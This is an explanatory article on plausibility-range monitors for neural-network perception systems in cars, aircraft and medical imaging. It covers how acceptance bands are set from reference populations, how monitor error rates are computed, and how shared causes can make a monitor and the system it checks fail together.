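# Plausibility-range monitors for learned perception systems and how to set their acceptance bands

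## What a plausibility-range monitor does

A plausibility-range monitor is a separate check on a learned perception system, a program trained on labelled examples to interpret sensor data. Such programs, today nearly always neural networks, classify images, draw boxes around the objects in a street scene, or outline an organ on a CT scan. The monitor calculates a quantity from one of these outputs, such as the height of a detected person or the volume of an outlined liver, and flags the output if that quantity falls outside a range taken from known cases. Doctors have long read blood tests in a similar way. The report prints a reference interval beside each result, conventionally the central 95% of values in a reference group, and the doctor looks again at results outside it.

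Perception systems need indirect checks of this sort because their outputs in use cannot be compared with correct answers, such as the pedestrian locations that human annotators mark in a test set. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) lists four ways in which an object detector's output can be wrong: it misses an object, reports one that does not exist, assigns the wrong class, or gets the size wrong. A monitor has to infer these errors at run time because it cannot observe them directly.

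### A pedestrian four metres tall

In an invented example with assumed numbers, a car's object detector reports a pedestrian and draws a box 200 pixels tall around the figure. Another sensor measures the distance to the figure as 20 metres, and the camera has a focal length equivalent to 1,000 pixels. For a simple camera, real height equals distance times height in pixels, divided by focal length in pixels, so the box implies a person 20 × 200 / 1,000 = 4 metres tall. The monitor accepts pedestrian heights between 0.8 and 2.1 metres, so it flags this detection.

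The detector here is the *monitored system*, the learned classifier, detector or segmentation model whose outputs the monitor checks. The interval from 0.8 to 2.1 metres is the *acceptance band*, and values inside it pass without a flag. The developers set the band in advance using measured values from a *reference population* of people, objects or scenes, say 10,000 pedestrians from recorded street scenes. The pedestrians the car encounters in use are the *operating population*. If the recordings came from business districts and the car now drives past a primary school, the two populations differ in height, and that difference is a *population mismatch*. Developers can also divide the reference population into *partitions*, subgroups by age, sex, class or site that each get their own band, if the monitor can determine which partition an output belongs to.

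The flag gives very little information about what went wrong. The box may include a lamp post behind the person, or the "pedestrian" may be a figure on a billboard. The detector may also have been right and the distance wrong. At 10 metres, the same box implies a person 2 metres tall, which is inside the band.

How the system should respond to a flag is a separate design decision that research has neglected. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) found that most studies do not go beyond raising the flag. The usual fallbacks for vehicles are handing control to a human driver, who may not react in time, and emergency braking, which is dangerous on a motorway. Milder responses include consulting a backup sensor or using a broader label, such as "vehicle" when the choice between "car" and "truck" is doubtful. Deleting the detection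 of the four-metre pedestrian would be a bad response, since the box may well contain a person.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2021) built a similar monitor in *Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions*. They divided the images of KITTI, a public driving dataset, into 54 regions and recorded the smallest and largest box sizes among the training labels for each object class in each region. The monitor flags any detection whose box size falls outside the interval for its class and region. It needs no distance sensor because position in the image roughly indicates distance. In one scene, the detector labelled a traffic light as a van, and the monitor flagged it because the training labels contained no van that small in that part of the image.

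### The four outcomes

A *failure* is an output of the monitored system that is wrong enough to matter for its use. The developers decide how large an error that is, because a bounding box a few pixels too wide may be harmless for braking but harmful for landing an aircraft. Once they have decided, every output is either correct or failed, and the monitor either flags it or lets it pass.

| | Flagged | Passed |
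|---|---|---|
| **Output failed** | caught failure | missed failure |
| **Output correct** | false alarm | correct pass |

A *false alarm* is a flag on a correct output. A *missed failure* is a failure whose measured quantity lies inside the band. Three rates follow from the four counts:

- *False-alarm rate* = false alarms / all correct outputs.
- *Sensitivity* = caught failures / all failures.
- *Precision of flags* = caught failures / all flags.

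In a hypothetical set of 10,000 detections, 200 are failures. The monitor flags 120 of the failures and 98 of the 9,800 correct detections. Its sensitivity is 60% and its false-alarm rate is 1%, but its precision is only 120/218, or 55%. Nearly half the flagged detections are correct, because correct detections far outnumber failures.

Published results often include only some of these rates. When Chen and colleagues ran their monitor on a real detector's output and checked the flags by hand, 42 of the 50 flags for abnormal size were right, a precision of 84%. They did not count the size errors the monitor missed, so its sensitivity on real errors is unknown. In a separate test, they altered correct labels at random, and the monitor caught 47 of 50 planted size errors with 6 false alarms. This is a sensitivity of 94% for random alterations, but a detector's own mistakes may be subtler.

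Other papers divide by all outputs instead. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested monitors on a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. They report a *safety gain* (failures flagged), a *residual hazard* (failures passed) and an *availability cost* (correct outputs flagged), each as a share of all images. With three monitors running together, the figures were 0.097, 0.105 and 0.311. The detector therefore failed on 20.2% of images. The monitors flagged 48% of those failures (sensitivity) and 39% of correct outputs (false-alarm rate), and 24% of the outputs they flagged were failures (precision). These percentages differ greatly from the reported shares, so the choice of denominator matters when comparing papers. None of the three monitors checked the size of the predicted box,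 so the result does not measure range checks on outputs.

A range check on detections cannot catch an object that the detector misses. If the detector misses a pedestrian, there is no box and so no height to check. In organ segmentation, a range check can catch a missing outline, because its volume is zero, which is outside any sensible band for an organ such as the liver.

### Hard limits and population bands

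A *hard limit* is a bound that no correct output can cross, set by physics or anatomy rather than statistics. For example, a height cannot be negative, and a patient's left kidney cannot lie to the right of the right kidney. Unless the measurement itself is in error, an output that crosses a hard limit is wrong, and developers can set the limit without a reference population. Monitors often combine hard limits with statistical bounds. In *Anatomy-Weighted CTDIvol from Routine CT Metadata*, Yamamoto (2026) checked organ outlines for correct left-right placement, which is a hard limit, and for a mass near published reference values, which is a statistical bound.

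A hard limit on height would catch a pedestrian box that implies a height of four metres, because no one is that tall. A box that implies 2.4 metres is harder to catch, as is a liver outline with half the typical volume. The hard limits on liver volume are zero and the volume of the patient's body, and almost every faulty outline falls between them. Most useful quantities vary between people or objects, and faulty values fall within or just outside the range of real ones. A bound tight enough to catch such faults has to come from population statistics, and it will exclude some correct outputs. For example, a band that holds the central 95% of correct values flags one correct output in twenty.

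Engineers also write down ranges that belong to neither group. Dario and colleagues specified the conditions under which their runway detector should operate, including a roll angle within 10 degrees either way and a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles along the approach. These ranges describe an intended use rather than hard limits. On 15.9% of the test images, the aircraft was outside the specified conditions and the detector was still correct. They also ran a check with statistical bands on each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, with the cut-offs at extreme quantiles of the training images. A plausibility-range monitor uses the same arithmetic as these two input checks but applies it to the network's outputs.

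### Where it stands among run-time checks

Ferreira and colleagues separate internal monitors, which developers train as part of the network, from external ones, which work independently of it. External monitors may examine the network's inputs, inner layers or outputs, or data from other sensors. Range checks on box sizes are a form of output monitoring, in the group that Ferreira and colleagues call consistency checking. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021), in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, also distinguish monitors that learn from past examples of the system succeeding and failing from those that need no such examples. A plausibility-range monitor needs none, and a safety team can build one for a network that it did not train and whose inner layers it cannot inspect. However, Ferreira and colleagues point out that outputs carry less detail than the inner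 layers, so an output monitor needs context from elsewhere. For a plausibility-range monitor, that context comes from the reference population.

Such filters predate the surveys. *3D Bounding Box Estimation for Autonomous Vehicles by Cascaded Geometric Constraints* (2019) removed false car detections by combining estimated depth, position and physical dimensions. About 1% of the detections were obviously wrong from their vertical position alone. Later work, including *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022), extended the idea to learned scores over many features.

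Readers may confuse the range check with three more familiar ones.

**The model's own confidence.** Most classifiers end in a softmax function, which rescales the network's raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. People read these numbers as probabilities, but they can be badly wrong. Cheng and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then gave it 10,000 pictures of clothing. It assigned a digit with a probability between 0.95 and 1 to around 4,000 of them. The height calculation for the pedestrian does not use the confidence score, so high confidence cannot get an implausible height accepted. However, the monitor also lets through a low-confidence detection of ordinary height, even though the low confidence is useful information.

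**Detection of unfamiliar inputs.** Out-of-distribution detection tries to recognise inputs unlike the training data. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) used images already known to be familiar or unfamiliar to simulate a perfect detector, and counted how many classifier errors it would reject across 27 datasets and two networks. Even when the unfamiliar images showed new classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most tests, because classifiers also fail on ordinary images. It missed more with altered images and deliberate attacks. It also rejected many correct answers. For example, it would reject every image at one level of added brightness, although the classifier still got about 80% of them right. A range monitor can catch an absurd output even when the image is ordinary, but it won't flag a strange image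 if the output looks normal.

**Comparison with a second model.** Disagreement between two models suggests that at least one is wrong. The comparison works best when the models err independently. Models trained on the same data may well make the same mistake, and if both report the four-metre pedestrian, the comparison misses the error. A range monitor instead uses a fact about human height that neither model had to learn. However, a second model may recognise that a tree trunk 1.75 metres tall is not a pedestrian, which a height band cannot do. The separate checker in *Plausibility Verification For 3D Object Detectors Using Energy-Based Optimization* (2022) runs in parallel with a car detector, as a second model would, but scores each detection against simple prior knowledge about cars. It significantly reduced the number of false detections.

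### Unusual is not the same as wrong

The acceptance band describes which values are usual, but its users want to know which outputs are wrong. A monitor can therefore flag correct outputs and miss wrong ones. A person on stilts is a correct detection with an implausible height. Yamamoto's mass check flagged a spleen 4.5 times its reference mass, but the outline accurately traced an enlarged organ. An outline that includes neighbouring tissue on one side and misses part of the organ on the other can still have exactly the right volume.

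A range monitor checks something measurable in place of what its users care about. Methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs have the same problem. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that many of them test whether an input produces atypical internal features or low confidence, rather than whether it came from a different source, and that this causes errors that no tuning can remove.

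It is easy to report a monitor's flag rate as a failure rate. *When Do Cheap Probes Predict Expensive Training?* (2026) includes an audit of automatic organ outlines on some 47,000 CT reconstructions, in which 1.5 to 1.8% of cases failed, meaning that an outline was missing or had a physiologically implausible volume. This is a rate of flags, since it may include accurate outlines of abnormal organs and leaves out every faulty outline with an ordinary volume. The audit handled a second collection of scans more carefully. It rejected ten outlines for an absent or nearly empty liver, and marked another 242 scans as having an outlying liver volume but kept them.

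A little algebra shows what is missing. Let *p* be the share of outputs that are failures, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-alarm rate. Then

precision of flags = *s p* / (*s p* + *f* (1 − *p*)).

With the earlier assumed figures (*s* = 0.6, *f* = 0.01, *p* = 0.02), the precision is 55%. If the detector improves until only 0.2% of its outputs fail and the monitor stays the same, the precision drops to about 11%. Developers can estimate *f* from a reference population of correct cases, but only while that population resembles the operating population. Because it contains no failures, they cannot use it to estimate how often a failure produces an unusual value (*s*) or how often failures occur (*p*). For those, they have to collect the monitored system's actual mistakes, including those the monitor accepted.

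## Choosing what to measure and keeping the check independent

How often a failure produces an unusual value depends mostly on what the monitor measures. Designers start from the failures that matter for the intended use, such as an organ outline that extends into neighbouring tissue, and ask which measurable quantities each failure would change and by how much. A quantity is worth checking if failures change it by more than it varies among correct outputs.

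For example, if the volumes of correct liver outlines are normally distributed with a mean of 1,500 ml and a standard deviation of 300 ml, a band covering the central 95% runs from about 910 to 2,090 ml. A fault that cuts 750 ml off the outline shifts the volume by 2.5 standard deviations and pushes about 70% of the affected outlines out of the band. A leak that adds 200 ml shifts it by only two-thirds of a standard deviation, so the monitor flags about 10% of those outlines, not much more than the 5% of correct ones it flags. Volume is therefore a good check for collapsed outlines but not for small leaks.

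Designers can often narrow the acceptance band by removing a known source of variation from the measured quantity. With the camera from the pedestrian example, a person 1.7 metres tall is 170 pixels tall at 10 metres and 34 pixels tall at 50 metres. A band in pixels has to cover both heights, so a box drawn twice as tall as the person will usually pass. If the monitor converts the height to metres, the same box measures 3.4 metres and fails. However, the check then also depends on the distance measurement.

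The table shows how four common failures affect four quantities.

| Failure | Size | Mass | Speed | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | Unusual if the two classes differ in size | Unusual if the two organs differ in mass | Unusual if the object moves too fast for its label | Unusual if the labelled class does not occur there |
| Leaked or collapsed mask | Rises or falls with the volume | Follows the volume | Not applicable to a still scan | Centre shifts if the fault is on one side |
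| Wrong distance | Grows or shrinks in proportion | Not measured | False jumps between frames | Off the road, or above or below the ground |
| Ghost object | Often ordinary | Not measured | Often ordinary | Sometimes off the road or in mid-air |

Mass appears only for organs, where a CT scan supplies both volume and density. Some of the other entries are weaker checks than they look. Size, for example, exposes only large distance errors. If the distance estimate is 20% too long, a 1.7-metre person appears to be 2.04 metres tall, which is still inside the band of 0.8 to 2.1 metres.

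For ghost objects, which exist only in the detector's output, position is often the better choice. In *A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems*, Geissler, Unnervik and Paulitsch (2020) checked objects reported by roadside sensors against a digital map. They multiplied the belief in each object by exp(−*D*/3.5), where *D* is its distance in metres from the nearest road square and 3.5 metres is a typical lane width. This reduces the belief to 37% of its original value for an object 3.5 metres off the road and to 6% for one 10 metres off, but leaves it unchanged for a ghost in the middle of a lane.

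### Why the band must belong to a class

A class label such as "pedestrian" has no numeric range, but a monitor can check it against a measurement. If an object labelled "pedestrian" has a measured speed of 15 m/s (54 km/h), which is faster than any sprinter, either the label or the speed is wrong.

The check works only if each object class has its own band. A single band for all road users has to allow for the height of a lorry and the speed of a car on a motorway. Geissler and colleagues used general limits of this kind, with maximums of 5 metres for height and width, 25 metres for length and 80 m/s for speed. These limits would accept a pedestrian measured as four metres tall or moving at 15 m/s.

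Another check links size to speed. An object less than 2 metres in both length and width is implausible if it moves faster than 20 m/s. The check uses size instead of the class label because some kinds of sensor cannot identify classes reliably. However, this groups pedestrians with cyclists, and the limit has to allow for a fast cyclist, so a pedestrian moving at 15 m/s still passes. A car partly hidden behind another vehicle may also look small enough to fail. Perhaps for that reason, a failed check moves the belief in the object to "unknown" instead of "does not exist".

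Class-specific bands catch some confusions in one direction only. A car labelled as a pedestrian leaves the pedestrian speed band when it drives at an ordinary speed, but not while it is parked. A pedestrian labelled as a car never leaves the car speed band, because cars also move at walking pace, so catching that error requires a size band. If two classes overlap in both size and speed, as cars and small vans do, neither band will catch most confusions between them, even if the monitor scores the two quantities jointly.

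### A dictionary of sizes and places

Chen and colleagues take this idea further in their box-size monitor, which has a separate band for each class in each region of the image. They build a dictionary of these bands from the detector's training labels. For each labelled object, the program finds the region that contains the centre of the object's box. If the dictionary has no band for that class in that region, the program creates one whose lower and upper limits both equal the object's size. Otherwise, it widens the existing band just enough to include the new object. Cars of size 2.8 and then 2.7 in the same region produce a band from 2.7 to 2.8.

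In use, the monitor looks up each detection by class and region. It flags an abnormal size if the detection's size is outside the stored interval. If there is no entry, it reports an abnormal location, because the training labels contain no object of that class in that region. The band for position is therefore a list of permitted regions. An object near a border could fall on the wrong side by a few pixels, so Chen and colleagues suggest also adding entries for the neighbouring regions.

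The location check did worse than the size check on planted errors, catching 27 of 34 with 5 false alarms. Chen and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the low variety of the eleven driving scenes used to build the dictionary. If no cyclist appeared in the upper left of those scenes, the check flags every later cyclist there. On a real detector's output, the location check raised only four flags. All were correct, but four are too few to judge the check by.

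A longer version of the dictionary stores pairs of consecutive frames, so it can flag an object that disappears where no object of its class disappeared in training. Objects normally disappear at the edges of the image, so a car that disappears in the middle is suspicious. This check caught 109 of 112 planted losses with 10 false alarms. On real detections, 486 of its 565 flags were right, a precision of 86%.

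Range checks cannot detect missed objects, and the vanishing check only partly makes up for this. It can catch an object that the detector found earlier and then lost, but not one that it never found. *Real-Time Explainable Plausibility Verification for DNN-based Automotive Perception* (Keser, 2023) proposes building the plausibility check into the network itself. That might reduce missed objects, but it would make the check much less independent.

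### Taking the measurement from another sensor

The dictionary monitor reads class, position and size from the detector it is checking, and only the band comes from elsewhere. It can therefore find contradictions within an output, such as a van the size of a traffic light, but it accepts any internally consistent error, such as a nonexistent car reported at an ordinary size in an ordinary lane.

A second sensor can contradict the output as a whole. The checker in *Plausibility Verification For 3D Object Detectors Using Energy-Based Optimization* tests cars that a network has detected in camera images against data from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. It estimates the ground surface from the LiDAR points and calculates

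*E* = (*z* − *h*/2 − *g*)²,

where *z* is the height of the box's centre, *h* the height of the box and *g* the height of the ground beneath it. The value is zero for a car standing on the road. With the cut-off of 0.5, a level box fails once it hovers about 0.7 metres above the ground. A similar term penalises boxes that tilt relative to the road.

If a box passes these tests, the checker compares shape. It fits a flexible model of a car to the LiDAR points inside the box and measures how far the points lie from the model's surface. In one scene the detector had labelled a truck as a car, and the points did not fit. Noise and motion smearing in the second sensor, the LiDAR, also made the checker reject some real cars. The fitting averaged 680 milliseconds per detection on an ordinary processor, too slow for a system that processes ten frames a second.

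*A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain et al., 2024) compares two complete perception channels, one using a camera and the other LiDAR. Its *function monitor* enforces the safety requirement that the system consistently detect every object inside a region of interest with at least two sources of sensor data. The monitor calculates this region from the vehicle's speed, steering angle, dimensions and braking ability, so that the region covers the area the vehicle is about to enter.

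Each channel supplies a list of objects with class, distance, width and height. The monitor discards objects outside the region and compares the rest across the two lists. Two objects match if their attributes differ by less than set thresholds, which the developers derive from a hazard analysis. Here the acceptance band applies to the difference between two measurements, so it needs no reference population of road users. Because the sensors run at different rates, the monitor allows a short time for each object's match to appear. If none does, it declares the lists inconsistent.

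Aslam and colleagues tried the monitor on a stationary model car at one-eighth scale, in three scenes:

- A wooden pedestrian stood outside the region, where only the LiDAR channel could detect it. The monitor reported consistency, because both filtered lists were empty.
- The pedestrian stood inside the region, again visible only to the LiDAR channel. The monitor reported inconsistency.
- A traffic light stood inside the region, visible to both channels. The monitor reported consistency.

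All three results were as intended. In the second scene, the comparison exposed the failure even though the camera channel had missed the pedestrian completely, which is an advantage over the dictionary monitor. But three static scenes show only that the logic works. They do not provide a sensitivity or false-alarm rate, or show how well the thresholds work when objects move or when two sensors measure the same object slightly differently.

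### When the monitor and the system fail together

If both channels miss the pedestrian, both lists are empty and the function monitor reports that they are consistent. When a single cause makes the monitored system and the monitor err together, this is a *common-cause failure*. Aslam and colleagues use different sensors for the two channels but the same compact object detector, YOLO Nano, so an object that this design recognises poorly may be missing from both lists. YOLO Nano doesn't output distances, so they calculated these from the LiDAR camera's point cloud, apparently for both lists. If so, an error in the point cloud would affect both distances in the same way.

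A calculation with assumed numbers shows why shared causes matter. Suppose 1% of outputs are failures and the monitor misses one failure in ten, regardless of the cause. Missed failures then make up 0.1% of outputs. Now suppose a fifth of the failures come from a cause that also makes the monitor fail. The monitor misses all of those (0.2% of outputs) and a tenth of the rest (0.08%), for a total of 0.28%. Reducing its miss rate on the rest to one in a hundred would lower the total only to about 0.21%.

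Sensors can share faults even when they work on different physical principles. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that systems combining camera, LiDAR and radar often assume that the sensors degrade independently. This assumption holds reasonably well when sunlight blinds a camera but does not affect the radar. It can fail when a software fault delays or freezes the data before the system combines it, or when a calibration fault shifts the positions of objects while each sensor still appears healthy.

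Overlapping sensors with separate mountings can reveal some calibration faults. Geissler and colleagues simulated twelve radars along 600 metres of a four-lane motorway and turned one of them by a few degrees. That radar began to miss objects that its neighbour detected, and the estimated probability that objects existed fell along the affected stretch. In another simulation, they made one radar confirm objects too easily. The rate of missed objects then rose significantly at the fault-free radars on either side, because they could not confirm the false objects their neighbour reported. Disagreement between sensors therefore shows roughly where a fault is, but not always which sensor has it. The analysis also assumes one fault at a time, so it does not cover causes that affect several radars together.

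Shared training data has a similar effect. Chen and colleagues build their dictionary from the same kind of labels that the detector learns from. If those labels contain too few small vans, the detector may handle small vans badly and the dictionary's band may be too narrow for them. A detector may also be biased towards the car sizes in its training region, and a band based on data from the same region would accept its biased estimates.

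It is practical to train some monitors on separate data from the perception model. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) took a publicly available, pretrained detector and used another driving dataset to learn the conditions in which it fails. They note that the monitor's training data need not overlap with the data for retraining the perception model.

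Label conventions are harder to notice because nobody regards them as faults. Suppose the annotators of a set of CT scans routinely include the gallbladder when they outline the liver. A model trained on their outlines will include it too, and so will the reference volumes if they come from the same annotators. The model's outlines will then all be slightly too large, and the check will pass them. Reference values from an outside source, such as organ weights from autopsies, could expose the error. They could also cause false alarms, because weighed and outlined organs may differ for legitimate reasons, such as blood draining out after death.

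### Predicting the measurement from physics

A physical model offers another kind of independence. The monitor calculates what the sensor should have measured if the output were correct, then compares this with the actual measurement. The acceptance band applies to the difference between the two.

In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025), a network locates known points of a runway in the image. The monitor then measures how poorly the points fit the single aircraft position that best accounts for all of them. If the errors behave as the system assumes, this statistic should follow a chi-squared distribution, a standard curve for sums of squared errors, so the limit can come from theory instead of a reference population. Values for the validation images closely matched the curve and were separated from the values obtained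 after the researchers moved the points at the far end of the runway by 184 metres. However, the mismatch would stay small if an error shifted all the points in the same way as a real change of position.

Engert, Zaumseil and Brandmeier (2026), in *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar*, built a more detailed physical check. It concerns a vehicle's heading, the direction in which it points, which matters in the moments before a crash because it affects where the vehicle will strike. A neural network receives the radar points from a single measurement cycle and predicts the vehicle's position, dimensions and heading. The check turns this prediction into an expected radar signature:

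1. From the predicted box and the position of the radar, it works out which sides of the vehicle face the sensor.
2. It divides the box into squares of 10 centimetres and estimates how strongly each one should reflect. The estimate depends on distance, on the angle of the surface, and on whether the square belongs to a wheel or the bodywork.
3. It estimates how many radar points each square should produce. Wheels get extra points because parts of a rolling wheel move at anything from zero to twice the vehicle's speed, and radar separates reflections by speed.

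It then compares the expected signature with the measured points in three strips along each of the box's four sides. The comparison uses the location of the points, their number, and the strength of the reflections.

The measure of mismatch is the *Wasserstein distance*, the least total movement that would turn one distribution into another. For values sorted into a row of equal bins it is

*W* = Σ |*P*ᵢ − *Q*ᵢ|,

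where *P*ᵢ and *Q*ᵢ are the shares of each distribution that lie in bin *i* or any earlier bin. Suppose the model expects half the points in bin 1 and half in bin 2. If the radar finds them in bins 3 and 4, the distance is 2 bins, and if it finds them in bins 9 and 10, the distance is 8. A simple bin-by-bin comparison would treat these as equally bad, since neither overlaps with the expectation.

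The program rotates the predicted box from −10 to +10 degrees in one-degree steps and repeats the comparison at each of the 21 headings. For each feature, it averages the Wasserstein distances over all sides and strips, then rescales the averages so that the best heading in that frame gets 0 and the worst gets 1. It adds the three rescaled values to get a score between 0 and 3, and the heading with the lowest score replaces the network's prediction. In one frame, the original heading scored about 1.7 and the best fit was 6 degrees away. The score also had a smaller dip near 1 degree, where a less thorough search might have stopped.

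Engert and colleagues tested the method on 1,192 real radar frames that they had not used to develop the physical model.

| Heading error | Network alone | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 3.50° | 2.84° |
| Standard deviation | 5.27° | 4.24° |
| 95th percentile | 11.16° | 9.37° |
| Frames with error below 2° | 34.5% | 41.8% |
| Frames with error of 5° or more | 23.7% | 15.9% |

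The mean error and the spread both fell by about 19%, and large errors became noticeably rarer. The improvement was highly significant in a statistical test over the frames, but frames from the same drive resemble one another, so the evidence is weaker than it would be with the same number of independent frames. The recordings also cover only one test vehicle in an indoor hall, with a stationary radar.

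The method both judges and corrects estimates, but the published results measure only the correction. Engert and colleagues do not set a limit beyond which the system should distrust a prediction, and they report neither a sensitivity nor a false-alarm rate for flags. The score cannot serve as a flag in its current form because the program rescales each feature within the frame. A low score therefore means that a heading fits better than the alternatives, even if all 21 fit badly, and even a ghost vehicle would have a best-fitting heading. A monitor would need to use the mismatch before rescaling, with an acceptance band derived from correct predictions.

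The monitor could instead flag any frame where the physical model makes a large correction, but the model is too imprecise for a tight limit. When Engert and colleagues gave it the true headings in 7,324 frames, it still changed them by 3.35 degrees on average. A rule that flagged every correction above 3 degrees would therefore flag many correct headings. Correcting every frame also may not make sense if the network improves, because the correction would usually make a nearly perfect heading worse.

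Those 7,324 frames were also the network's training data, and Engert and colleagues used them to fit several constants in the physical model, including the typical reflectivity of wheels and bodywork. The check also uses the same radar points as the network and takes the predicted position and dimensions as given. Only its equations for visibility and reflection are independent of the network. Stray reflections that distort the point cloud can therefore cause errors in both the prediction and the check.

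## Assembling the reference population

Once the developers have chosen a quantity, they need measured values of it from a reference population. These can come from published data, the developers' own labelled data, or past outputs of the monitored system. Published values take almost no effort to obtain, while labelling takes experts' time. Past outputs are plentiful and need no extra work to collect, but they include some of the failures that the monitor should catch.

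Medical laboratories have an established procedure for choosing the people behind their reference intervals.

### How laboratories choose their reference people

The standard guideline is *Defining, Establishing, and Verifying Reference Intervals in the Clinical Laboratory* (Horowitz, 2010), from the US-based Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI), which reaffirmed it unchanged in 2020. The recommended method is *direct sampling*, in which the laboratory defines a reference population, recruits people from it and measures them for this purpose. *Indirect methods for reference interval determination* (Jones, Haeckel and colleagues, 2018) describes two ways to select these people. The laboratory can apply its criteria before taking any samples, or sample widely and then exclude people based on their clinical details or other test results. In both cases the criteria must be independent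 of the quantity of interest. Excluding people for high cholesterol would make the cholesterol interval too narrow, and developers make the same mistake when they discard liver outlines merely for having an odd volume.

In *Reference charts for first‐trimester placental volume derived using OxNNet*, Mathewlynn, Nicolatino Starck and colleagues (2025) followed this procedure with outlines that a neural network, OxNNet, drew on three-dimensional ultrasound scans. They excluded pregnancies that ended in miscarriage, stillbirth or preterm birth, those with restricted fetal growth or a major anomaly, and those in which the mother had diabetes or high blood pressure. They kept babies who were merely small or large for their age. This left 2,547 pregnancies.

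These exclusions suit a chart of healthy pregnancies, but a plausibility-range monitor usually needs different ones because it should distinguish correct outputs from wrong ones, not healthy people from ill ones as a laboratory does. Several studies link a small placenta in early pregnancy to later pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in the mother's blood pressure. A monitor whose band was set from healthy pregnancies would therefore flag some accurate outlines of small placentas. Developers should exclude wrong outlines and unusable images, but keep ill patients in roughly the proportion expected in use.

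The guideline's usual minimum is 120 people per group. To judge the uncertainty of the 2.5th percentile without assuming a distribution, a laboratory needs at least one person below the true value. The chance that a sample of *n* people contains nobody below that value is 0.975ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at *n* = 119.

The required number also depends on the shape of the distribution. *Reference ranges for clinical electrophysiology of vision* recommends that the 90% confidence interval of each limit be narrower than a fifth of the whole reference interval. For normally distributed values, 55 people may be enough, while a strongly skewed quantity may need far more than 120. Mathewlynn and colleagues used a formula for the standard error of a percentile in normally distributed data:

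standard error = SD × √((1 + *z*²/2) / *n*),

where SD is the standard deviation and *z* is the percentile's position in standard deviations, −1.96 for the 2.5th. With 120 people the error is 0.16 standard deviations. Developers who aim to leave 2.5% of correct outputs below the lower edge could therefore easily end up with anything from 1.3% to 4.4%. With the 2,547 pregnancies, the error is only 0.034.

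### Published values

Published values, such as standard organ masses or vehicle dimensions in sales data, are the easiest reference data to obtain. However, someone else has chosen the population, the measuring method and the summary statistics, and the publication may not describe all of them.

Mathewlynn and colleagues found such gaps in earlier placental charts. One chart was based on 236 low-risk pregnancies, with no clear description of the women. Another, based on 128 cases, assumed a constant spread of volumes, although the spread changes as pregnancy advances. A third was based on 1,142 pregnancies and careful manual outlines, but gave only five percentiles, from the 5th to the 95th, without the coefficients for calculating others. A monitor with an acceptance band from the 5th to the 95th percentile would flag one correct outline in ten.

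The OxNNet charts come with code for calculating any percentile, but OxNNet measured all the volumes in them. If another program draws the edge of the placenta slightly further out, its volumes will be larger and a monitor will flag too many of them at the upper end. If the monitored system is OxNNet itself, the measuring method matches, but the chart already includes any constant bias in OxNNet. The scans also came from one London hospital and two models of ultrasound machine.

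A large published population can still be better than a small local one. Little, Alyas and colleagues (2025), in *Brain Morphology Normative modelling platform for abnormality and Centile estimation*, pooled brain scans of 3,276 healthy people aged 5 to 95 from 21 sites. In 56 patients with bipolar disorder, one strip of cortex appeared thicker than normal when compared with 26 local controls (effect size 0.70), but thinner when compared with the large population (effect size −0.8). The
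 second result agrees better with an earlier large study, so the small control group had apparently reversed the direction of the difference. Users of the platform still have to supply some healthy controls from their own scanner so that it can correct for differences between sites.

### The developers' own labelled data

Labelled data come from the right kind of image, and a person has drawn or checked every outline. But labelling is expensive, so labelled sets are often small. According to *OpenBrain* (2026), which accompanies a large collection of automatic brain outlines, four well-known sets of manually labelled brain scans contain 18, 30, 40 and 101 people, all fewer than 120.

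*Population-Scale Segmentation of Penile Tissue in DIXON MRI using Deep Learning* (Ernsting, Kordes and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the work involved in assembling a reference population. It describes a network trained to outline the penis, including its internal part, on scans from UK Biobank, a British research database. Two annotators outlined the organ by hand in 169 scans of about 90 slices each, or more than 15,000 slices. The 169 scans are enough for one reference group of 120 but not for two.

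Labels also vary with the annotator. Both annotators outlined the same 24 scans, and their average Dice score was 0.82, where 1 means identical outlines and 0 means no overlap. At 0.82, the two outlines could have equal volumes, or one could be up to 30% smaller than the other. A band based on one annotator's labels may therefore be slightly wrong for a system trained on another's.

Selection can also leave gaps in the reference population. Ernsting and colleagues annotated only scans that showed the whole organ. That is sensible for training a network, but the labelled set can't be used to estimate how often a scan cuts the organ off. Chen and colleagues attributed the false alarms of their location check to similar gaps in driving data.

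### Past outputs of the monitored system

A hospital that has run a segmentation model for a year may have tens of thousands of organ volumes on file. Laboratories use similar records for *indirect sampling*, in which they take stored results from routine care, which come from both healthy and ill people, and use statistics to estimate the distribution among the healthy. Jones and colleagues, writing for a committee of the International Federation of Clinical Chemistry, encourage this because it is fast and cheap, and because the stored results reflect the laboratory's actual equipment, procedures and patients. However, it needs larger samples. As a rough guide, they call 1,000 people a small number and 10,000 a large one, and cite a recommended minimum of 400 per partition.

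Several of their precautions carry over to perception systems:

- **Use one result per patient.** Ill people have more tests, so they would otherwise count too often. In driving data, a car waiting beside the camera at a red light can produce hundreds of nearly identical heights, so developers should take one value per tracked object.
- **Check that the method stayed the same.** A new version of the monitored system may draw slightly larger outlines, so developers should not mix its outputs with older ones.
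- **Filter with other information.** A laboratory can drop a thyroid result if a related hormone is abnormal. Mathewlynn and colleagues compared the outlines from two versions of OxNNet and inspected the scans on which they disagreed strongly.

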